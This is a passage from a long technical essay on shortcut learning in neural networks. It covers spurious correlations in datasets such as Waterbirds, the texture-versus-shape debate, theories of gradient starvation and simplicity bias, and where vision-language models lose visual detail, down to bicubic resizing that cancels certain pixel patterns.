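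The same network had labelled every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions without learning what distinguishes the birds. A network stopped after a single pass through the training data had less chance to memorise them, and its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. It behaved almost exactly like a rule that used only the background, which would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. A network can take a shortcut on most of its data and overfit the rest.

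Similar gaps between average and worst-group accuracy appear in data that, unlike the pasted birds, nobody arranged to produce them. In a collection of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women. A network trained to recognise blond hair had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but 41.1% on the worst group. In a collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" often accompany the label "contradiction" because of how the paid writers composed the sentences. Average accuracy there was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

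Does a network that takes a shortcut lose the intended feature, or keep it and not use it? Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated the two by training some stages of a network on skewed data and the rest on clean data. In the simplest case, the network has a feature extractor f and a final classifier c. Let s mark a part trained on skewed data and k a part trained on clean data. The extra errors caused by the skew then split into two parts:

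err(c_s, f_s) − err(c_k, f_k) = [err(c_s, f_s) − err(c_k, f_s)] + [err(c_k, f_s) − err(c_k, f_k)]

The first bracket is the added error that disappears when only the classifier is trained on clean data. The second is the added error that remains because the skewed extractor no longer supplies the features the task needs. If the skew raises the error from 10% to 40%, and training only the classifier on clean data lowers it to 18%, the missing features account for 8 of the 30 added percentage points.

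The researchers used Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs, and small pictures with a digit blended into one corner as a hint. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the intended one. The balance varied with the dataset and the network's design.

### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image networks is that the networks recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures in 16 categories. A program made the pictures by repainting photographs of objects in the textures of other objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category.

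The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The shape preference is the share of these answers that matched the shape. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape preference of 81%, so the original preference was not a fixed property of the design. The accuracies also fit the definition of a shortcut, since the ordinary network's top five guesses included the right label for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of repainted pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. BagNets, which use only small patches, did badly on the repainted pictures even after training on them.

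Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture images also contained colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer might have come from either. The program spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so the texture class filled more of the picture than the shape class. The buttons people clicked showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice shows which cue a network favours when cues conflict, but not which cue it needs in ordinary photographs.

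They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3 × 3 grid for the overall outline and 6 × 6 for local parts. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy 20 people and three of the networks kept.

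| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP image encoder | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The fine shuffle hurt the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the contours of parts) and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

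The fine shuffle also creates many false edges where unrelated pieces meet, and these could confuse a network whichever cue it normally relies on. The smoothing was also incomplete. By the researchers' own measures, about half of the texture remained with almost the same settings. They acknowledge both problems. People lost less than the basic ResNet-50 under every change, so the results don't show that people depend more on any one cue. People seem better at using the cues that remain.

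Part of the dispute is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a region filled with small bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of one of those bottles as local shape. A network that recognises bottles from a few curved edges could therefore be texture-biased by the first definition and shape-reliant by the second.

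In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original cue-conflict pictures are hard to recognise. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, their top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The shape-preference ratio also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that is right about 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape preference, 80%, as one that is right about 80% and 20%.

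Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate pictures. They score each picture 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers, so second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. They average these scores for each cue and take the ratio of the two averages. By this measure, a ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures.

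The new figure is not simply a correction of the old one. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as a strawberry, so the balance between shape and texture depends on which categories they chose. Their test also measures whether a network can use each cue when it appears alone, but a network that can use both may still follow texture when the two conflict.

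There is good evidence that older ImageNet networks relied on local detail much more than people do, largely because of how they were trained. But the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture no longer looks defensible.

### Hospitals and background voices

Shortcuts also occur outside photographs of objects, where they are harder to notice. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. It did well on scans from those hospitals and much worse on scans from others. As Bell and Wang recount, the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token helped identify the hospital, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

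A calculation with invented numbers shows how well a model can score by identifying the hospital, without detecting any signs of pneumonia. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. The model gives every scan from the first hospital the same high score and every scan from the second the same low one. If we pick one sick patient and one healthy patient at random, and count ties as half, the sick patient has the higher score 76% of the time. At a single new hospital, every scan gets the same score, so the figure falls to 50%.

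Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that systems for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed at new hospitals.

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They had deliberately made it a bad classifier, choosing training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to test whether people would notice the fault. This widely cited case shows that a classifier can learn such a rule, but not how often this happens by accident.

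In recordings, one sound often accompanies another. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) studied five target sounds, each paired with a second sound that naturally occurs with it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips with the second sound and another on target clips without it, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip. The scores below average the percentage of target clips recognised and the percentage of clips without the target correctly rejected, so guessing gives 50.

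| Target and second sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 89.9 |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 76.2 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 85.6 |

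The clearest example is a classifier trained on clips in which liquid sounds always occurred with a woman's voice. It scored little better than chance on clips without the voice, while the classifier trained without voices scored 82.9 on the same clips. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that classifiers also learned shortcuts for applause, bird and car sounds, because the scores fell significantly when the second sound was missing.

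The classifier that had never trained on birds with wind also scored about 8 points higher on the windy clips, so those clips may have been easier. That could account for nearly half of the 18-point fall for birds.

The researchers also tried to find the shortcuts without knowing them in advance. They silenced parts of each clip to find the moments that the classifier's answer depended on, had six audio-language models describe those moments, and had a language model look for recurring descriptions. For the classifiers trained with the second sound, this method produced "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquid. For birds, it produced only "continuous sound" when the right answer was wind. The descriptions for dogs did not mention a clock, which agrees with the scores.

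### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and recorded the papers' reasons for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave several.

| Reason | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 28% |
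| A person would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

The least common reason for calling a correlation spurious is that it meets the definition used in statistics. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, describes a spurious correlation as one that is coincidental or due to an outside variable. For images, a causal definition has to allow for causes in both directions, because a cow produces the outline in its photograph. *Spawrious* (2023) therefore calls a feature non-causal only if neither the feature nor the class causes the other. Grass meets this condition, but the outline does not.

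A correlation can be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could therefore predict tidal range fairly well from moonlight. This correlation is spurious under a causal definition, but not under a definition based on the conditions of use, as long as the model only has to work on Earth under clear skies.

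A purely statistical definition has the opposite problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines a proposal that in language tasks every association between a single word and the label is spurious, because the surrounding words can always reverse its meaning. Eisenstein's counterexample uses short restaurant reviews. Suppose half are about pizza and half about sushi, and the four combinations of food and opinion have these probabilities:

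| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

A review of pizza is then positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 80% if α is 0.6. The word "pizza" predicts the label, but the correlation is spurious by almost any definition. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review does not change the reviewer's opinion, and in a town with better sushi, α could be negative and the prediction would fail.

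The word "delicious" also predicts a positive review, so under the statistical definition it is no different from "pizza". Its association with the label disappears only if reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". If "was" and "wasn't" are balanced in the same way, no single word predicts the opinion, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it, as with the pair of gloves. Whether a word is informative alone is therefore a separate question from whether the label depends on it. Eisenstein argues that only knowledge of the subject can settle which correlations are a real threat.

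*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features more finely, by how necessary and how sufficient each is for the label. The word "pizza" in a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sentiment label. In "wasn't delicious", "wasn't" is necessary for the negative label, because replacing it with "was" makes the review positive. It is not sufficient, because "wasn't disappointing" is positive.

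The human norm is easy to apply to cows and camels, where nearly everyone agrees on what matters, but it works less well elsewhere. Bell and Wang note that most research on human perception has studied people in Western, educated, rich societies, and that some findings about vision change when researchers repeat the tests in other places. Human perception is also not always the right standard, since a hospital might want a model that uses signs of disease no radiologist can see.

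Backgrounds are a hard case because people use them too. Suppose a brown shape in the distance could equally well be a cow or a camel, and 95% of such animals on grass are cows. Someone who answers "cow" because of the grass will be right 95% of the time, while someone who ignores the grass can only guess. It would be strange to call the first person's reasoning a mistake. *Spawrious* locates the harm in cases where the background alone triggers the label, with no animal in the picture. The network that reported sheep on empty hills made this error.

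It seems most useful to judge a correlation by the conditions in which the model is meant to be used. A camera that counts animals on one grassy farm can rely on grass for years, but the same rule is a shortcut in a phone app for travellers. This makes "shortcut" a relative term. A stricter definition, which required a correlation to hold everywhere, would make every rule a shortcut because, as Bell and Wang observe, no rule works under every possible condition. Anyone who calls a rule a shortcut should therefore name the conditions under which it fails.

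### Mismatches that have other causes

Many differences between people and models are not due to shortcuts, because they have nothing to do with correlations in the training data. The kitchen scales that gave two oranges the same recorded mass had not learned anything, and neither had the tokeniser that separates two identical-looking spellings of "lemon". An encoder with 768 outputs must be insensitive to most directions of change in a photograph, even if its training data are perfectly balanced.

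Shortcuts also don't explain mismatches specific to one network. If a correlation in the data caused a mismatch, we would expect other networks trained on the same data to share it, at least in part. But other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers that Feather and colleagues made from a standard network.

Geirhos and colleagues say that shortcut learning at least partly explains adversarial examples. Some adversarial examples alter faint patterns that predict the label in genuine photographs. A rule based on such patterns is a shortcut if the model is supposed to withstand small changes, but not if it will only ever receive unaltered photographs. Other adversarial examples exploit a quirk of a single network rather than a pattern in the data, so shortcuts do not explain them.

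A spurious correlation in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model. In one of the audio training sets, every dog clip also contained the sound of a clock, and none of the other clips in that experiment was chosen for having one. The classifier could have learned to use the clock sound to identify dogs, but it did just as well when the clock was missing.

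## Why training favours some features over others

How well a feature predicts the label does not by itself determine whether a network will use it. The dog classifier did not need the clock that appeared with every dog, while the Waterbirds network relied heavily on backgrounds that matched the bird only 95% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. A background that fills most of a picture may be much more available than the shape of a beak, even if the beak is more predictive.

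### A large feature and a reliable one

Suppose each object has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. Feature A is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label for 95% of the objects. Feature B is 1 or −1, and its sign always matches the label. B is more predictive, but A is more available because it is ten times as large.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to learn a classifier, gives the features weights w_A and w_B, adds them up to get a score, s = w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B, and predicts the sign of s. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for these labels is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Each step of gradient descent changes the weight of a feature x in proportion to the average, over all the objects, of

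y·x / (1 + e^(ys))

Here 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label, so the objects it gets most wrong have the most influence.

If both weights start at zero, this probability is ½ for every object. The average of y·x_A is 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9, and the average of y·x_B is 1, so the first step changes the weights in the ratio 4.5 to 0.5. The score multiplies each weight by its feature, so A contributes 4.5 × 10 = 45 for every 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from B. After one step, A therefore contributes 90 times as much to the score as B, although B is the better predictor.

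The objects on which A and B disagree eventually reverse this. With a learning rate of 0.01, A's contribution reaches about 2.8 within 50 steps and then almost stops growing, because it cannot exceed ln 19, or about 2.94, while B's is near zero. At that limit, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 5% on the 95% of objects where A is right and 95% on the 5% where A is wrong, so their effects on A's weight cancel. B's weight keeps growing because B is right about every object, and after roughly 2,400 steps B contributes more than A and the model labels every object correctly. If training continues, A's contribution settles near 1.5 while B's grows without limit.

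Now suppose A is also always right. No object reverses the changes to the weights, and every step changes A's weight 10 times as much as B's. This ratio also gives the maximum-margin solution, which, among weights of a given overall size, leaves the objects as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that linear models trained by gradient descent approach this solution whenever a weighted sum can separate the classes. A now contributes 10 × 10 = 100 parts of the score and B contributes 1, so A accounts for 100/101 of the score however long training lasts. If A is wrong about a later object, the model will be wrong too.

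This mistake would not occur in the 95% case with a filter that scores features by correlation, because correlation does not depend on a feature's size. Dividing A by 10 before training would also remove its advantage. Rescaling is easy with two known features, but a network computes its features from pixels during training, so nobody has a list of them to rescale.

### When one feature leaves nothing for the others to correct

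In the version where A is always right, B's weight starts behind and nearly stops growing. After 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, B's contribution to the score reaches about 2.2 if we train on B alone, but only about 0.07 if A is present. A has already made the model confident about every object, so 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is close to zero and B's weight hardly changes.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. It arises from the limits of cross-entropy during training, and Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues published a formal theory of it in 2021. According to Hermann and colleagues, the theory assigns each feature a strength that determines which features are likely to dominate. They object that strength combines predictivity and availability, so you can't tell from it which of the two made a feature dominate.

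### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues varied reliability and availability independently by generating data from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. The sign of the intended feature's number matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was at most that reliable. They spread both numbers over 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its number by a larger factor.

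Because both features carry information about the label, even an ideal classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it than on the other feature, even though it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear stages than in purely linear ones.

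The same bias appeared in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two numbers. A ResNet-18, a small standard network, was biased towards the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy rose again when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. This suggests that backgrounds are so available partly because of their area and colour.

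A feature also becomes less available when extracting it takes more processing. When Hermann and colleagues passed the intended feature through extra layers of a random network, which a model would have to undo, shortcut bias increased. How much processing a feature needs depends on the form of the input. The network that told stars from moons by position received pixels. If it can weight each pixel separately, a single sum, with positive weights at the top right and bottom left and negative weights elsewhere, separates the two classes. If it had received height and side instead, it would have needed to compute their exclusive-or, which is more complicated.

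Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary before scaling. Predictivity rises with μ, so if two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the one with the larger scale. The derivation assumes that objects in a class hardly vary, which would make both features nearly perfect predictors, so applying the rule to a feature that is right 85% of the time is questionable. The rule also gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

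In the same theory, linear networks have no availability bias. This only seems to contradict the example with A and B, because the theorem measures whether rescaling the class averages changes the shape of the learned function. Under its assumptions, a linear network can learn only one function, up to a constant factor, so the shape cannot change. That function still gives each feature a weight of a·μ, just as the first step of logistic regression did. Linear models also had little bias in the experiments, but I suspect this was because their training data contained many conflicting cases to correct the weights.

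### Simplicity bias

Size and depth affect how easy a feature is to learn, and so does the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. A rule that needs one cut is easier to learn than one that needs several. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best accuracy from it. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four.

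In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once did not affect it. Even with 249 slab features, the network used only the linear one, although networks trained without the linear feature learned the slab features and were 100% accurate.

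A second dataset put a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. Every picture in one class had a 0 above a car, and every picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. ResNet-50 and three other image networks classified the pictures perfectly, but swapping the vehicles at random left their scores essentially unchanged. One of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digit to use, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. With the digit present, the networks treated a 0 above a car and a 0 above a truck as identical, which would be excessive invariance if the task were to recognise vehicles. The networks were also excessively sensitive. Adding the same small pattern to every picture, which changed almost nothing but a few pixels of the digit, was enough to fool one of them.

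In a simpler case, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on inputs containing a linear feature, a three-band feature and random noise, relies almost exclusively on the linear feature. The maximum-margin solution would have used both features, so the proofs about linear models do not predict what this network does.

In the most surprising experiment, a simple linear feature was right for only 95% of the examples, while many 7-slab features were right for all of them. In the example with A and B, the conflicting 5% eventually shifted the weight to the reliable feature, but here the networks still depended on the linear feature alone. They were right on 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples but only about 94% to 95% of new ones. They must have memorised many of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network apparently did, so little training error was left to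 make them learn the slab features. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values and weight decay values, but none helped.

Averaging several networks or using adversarial training did not make the networks use the complex features either. It is less clear whether photographs produce such an extreme preference. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have shown this bias on semi-synthetic data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The digit is obviously a separate part of a stacked picture, but no such line divides a cow's shape from everything else in a photograph.

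### A proof for a label that needs two features together

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed mathematically how a simple and a complex feature compete throughout training. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two values, the same pattern as the paired gloves. The third value matches the label except in a proportion p of cases, and the remaining values are noise. The model is a two-layer ReLU network trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step.

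Of the three values, only the third correlates with the label by itself. Early in training, the weights for the spurious feature and the exclusive-or both grow geometrically, but the spurious feature gets an extra push at each step that is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this factor is about 100. Once the network classifies the examples that follow the spurious rule with high confidence, the gradient shrinks and the weights for the exclusive-or almost stop growing. This process is much like gradient starvation.

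LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the spurious feature still dominates at the point where the network would have learned the exclusive-or if the third value had been noise. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the spurious correlation and 0% on the exceptions.

The theorem requires the correlation to be nearly perfect, with p shrinking faster than 1/log d. If p stays fixed, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the exclusive-or overtook the spurious feature after about 500 steps when there were enough exceptions. The network kept the spurious feature, with some units responding to it and others to the exclusive-or.

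In a simplified model of a single unit, the spurious feature stops growing when its contribution to the score reaches ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. For p = 5%, this limit is 2.94, the same as for feature A. The exclusive-or, which is the intended feature, then grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/p), or about 0.28 for p = 5% and 0.014 for p = 0.1%. With one-fiftieth as many exceptions, the intended feature therefore takes roughly twenty times as long to catch up.

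These results explain how a network can miss a feature that it is able to represent and has enough examples to learn. They come from a setting very different from that of a large image model, which has many layers, starts from earlier training and receives pictures whose features overlap. The theorem also covers training only up to a particular moment, so it does not prove that longer training would never help.

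Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that the way training groups its examples also matters. In their model, examples compete to steer the parameters towards one feature or the other, and gradient descent favours the shortcut when it uses the whole training set but the intended feature when it uses small random batches. In their experiments with coloured digits, the network learned colour before shape, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. It is also hard to reconcile with the search by Shah and colleagues, in which no batch size helped, though the two groups used very different data.

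### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

All these accounts depend on models learning some features faster than others. We can calculate the speed using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ would change the model's output for input x. To compute it, we list how fast the output changes with each parameter, once for x and once for x′, and take the dot product of the two lists.

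In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training. The network's output then splits into patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the network learns each one at its own speed. If training minimises the squared error, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the time. When the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 10 has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 1 is still at 63% of its starting value.

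For features A and B, with A right 95% of the time, the eigenvalues are about 100.8 and 0.19. The leading eigenfunction is almost the same as feature A. The remaining learning is mainly about how to handle cases where A and B disagree, and by this measure it is more than 500 times slower.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves a similar result for linear networks when the data form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Directions that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. The clusters that follow the shortcut are larger because they contain most of the training examples.

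The advantage can outlast training. Suppose the clusters' averages are at right angles to one another and have length 1, each cluster varies by σ² in every direction, and a cluster holds a share π of the data. With squared error, the best weight for that cluster's direction has size

π / (σ² + π)

Variation within the clusters (σ²) acts like a penalty on large weights, and it shrinks the weights most in directions with few examples. If σ² is 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, while one with 5% gets 0.17. If σ² is almost zero, both weights are close to 1.

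To counter gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising the square of the score so that the network cannot become too confident. Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as training with squared error, which can still favour the shortcut. In the example where A is always right, the penalty would limit the score but A would still contribute 100/101 of it, so overconfidence is not the only cause of shortcuts.

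To test the theory beyond linear networks, Lim and colleagues measured how closely labels aligned with the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On both Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, labels based on the shortcut aligned better than the true labels. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in the corner that indicated the label. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its alignment with the leading eigenfunctions increased.

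The proof about learning speed assumes a fixed kernel, while practical networks change their features as they train. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that eigenvalues may not predict a feature's final influence. Lengthening a cluster's average vector speeds up learning in that direction but can reduce the direction's final weight. Their alignment measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

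### Which layers are responsible

To find where in a network these preferences take effect, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and moved the boundary between blocks trained on clean data and blocks trained on skewed data one block at a time. A block's share of "encoding" is the part of the added error that disappears when that block also trains on clean data while the later blocks train on skewed data. Its share of "forgetting" is the part that becomes permanent when that block also trains on skewed data, even though the later blocks train on clean data.

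The table gives the shares, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In the small photographs, the spurious feature was a digit blended strongly into the corner. In Waterbirds it was the background, and in the celebrity photographs it was the person's gender. The spurious feature agreed with the label in nearly every picture in the skewed training sets. Small negative values are mostly noise.

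| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, corner digit | 2 | 11 | 26 | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| Encoding, background | 7 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 0 |
| Encoding, gender | 1 | −3 | 9 | 23 | 65 | 6 |
| Forgetting, corner digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 76 |
| Forgetting, background | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 67 |
| Forgetting, gender | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 80 |

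The table supports the order Tsoy and Konstantinov report, with encoding mostly in shallow layers and forgetting mostly in deep ones, but "shallow" is imprecise. The first block encoded very little. Gender, which takes more processing to recognise than a corner digit, had its largest effect in the fifth block in all four networks they tested. In a small transformer, the second and third blocks did about 80% of the corner digit's encoding.

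The term "forgetting" can also mislead. Across the four networks and three datasets, the last block, a single linear layer, accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. Most of the added error therefore disappears if only that layer trains on clean data, so the blocks below must still compute much of what the task needs. The network's representation can separate a gull from a woodpecker on the same lake even when its final answer does not. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which the intended and spurious features occupied different units, and it explains why retraining the last layer can work.

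These networks had learned general features from ImageNet before training on the skewed data, so they had some intended features to retain. A network that starts from random parameters may never learn the intended features. Even among these pretrained networks, the dataset and the network's design explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place, so the percentages probably don't apply to much larger models.

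### The same preference helps networks generalise

Large networks can fit training data even when the labels are random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that a network will be right about new examples. As with the ugly duckling theorem, something has to favour some of the rules that fit the training labels over the rest. Shah and colleagues discuss work by several researchers who argue that simplicity bias does this and is why networks generalise as well as they do.

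Suppose a network trains on a thousand photographs of lemons and limes. The rule "yellow means lemon" fits them all, but so does the same rule with an exception for one specific image outside the training set. Without a preference for simple rules, the network has no reason to choose the first. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, that preference leads the network to choose "grass means cow" over a rule about humps and necks. Training that removed the preference altogether would probably also prevent the network from telling lemons from limes in new photographs.

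Shah and colleagues reply that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on new data from the same source, as it did when their networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time. This convinces me that the bias is not always beneficial, but the result depended on having complex features that were always right and enough examples to learn them. With only a few examples, a network might do better with the 95% feature than with slabs it had only partly learned.

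## Where vision-language models lose visual differences

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. Most of them join parts that somebody first trained separately, so a visual difference can disappear inside one part or between two of them. A preprocessor, which is ordinary software with nothing learned in it, first resizes the picture to the dimensions the model expects. An image encoder turns the result into representations, usually one for each small patch. A small network called an adapter converts these into the form that a language model works with, and the language model combines them with the question to produce an answer. For a picture x and a question q, the answer is

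L(A(E(R(x))), q)

where R is the resizing, E the encoder, A the adapter and L the language model.

Suppose two photographs of a lemon are identical except that one shows two dark spots and the other shows three. Asked to count the spots, the model answers "two" both times. Resizing may have given both photographs the same pixel values. If resizing preserved the third spot, the encoder may have represented the photographs alike. If the encoder preserved it too, the adapter or the language model may not have used it. The wrong answer is the same in all three cases because the language model produces the most likely words given its input, and nothing in that input marks the third spot as missing.

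The cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the error.

| Where the difference disappears | What an experimenter would find | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Before the encoder | The resized pictures are identical | A closer crop or a higher resolution |
| In the encoder | The resized pictures differ, but their representations are the same or nearly so | A different encoder |
| After the encoder | The representations differ, but the answers do not | Retraining the adapter or the language model |

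### Before the encoder

The simplest way to halve the width of a picture is to replace each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. A row with brightness values of 100, 100, 100, 100 becomes 100, 100. A striped row with values of 130, 70, 130, 70 also becomes 100, 100.

Many models use bicubic resizing, which computes each new pixel from more of its neighbours. When it halves the width, a common version gives eight old pixels the weights

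−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3

and divides the sum by 256. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, show that this operation is blind to the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1. Adding any whole multiple of the pattern to four neighbouring pixels changes none of the new pixels, provided it starts at an even-numbered pixel, away from the picture's edge.

If four grey pixels all have a value of 100, adding 20 times the pattern makes them 120, 40, 160 and 80. The new pixel centred on them changes by

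(29 × 20 − 111 × 60 + 111 × 60 − 29 × 20) / 256 = 0

and the next one along changes by

(−3 × 20 + 9 × 60 + 29 × 60 − 111 × 20) / 256 = (−60 + 540 + 1,740 − 2,220) / 256 = 0

The other new pixels that overlap the pattern don't change either. The researchers repeated the pattern along many rows to draw bands that a person can see. They made two versions of each picture, one with two bands and one with three, so that the right answer to "how many bands?" differed between them. The preprocessor shrinks the width first, which gives every altered row the same values as the original row. Shrinking the height afterwards cannot restore the bands.

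The cancellation has to be exact. When the researchers instead calculated patterns with fractional brightness values and rounded them to whole numbers, about 1% of the resized values still differed, and none of 72 attempts produced a match.

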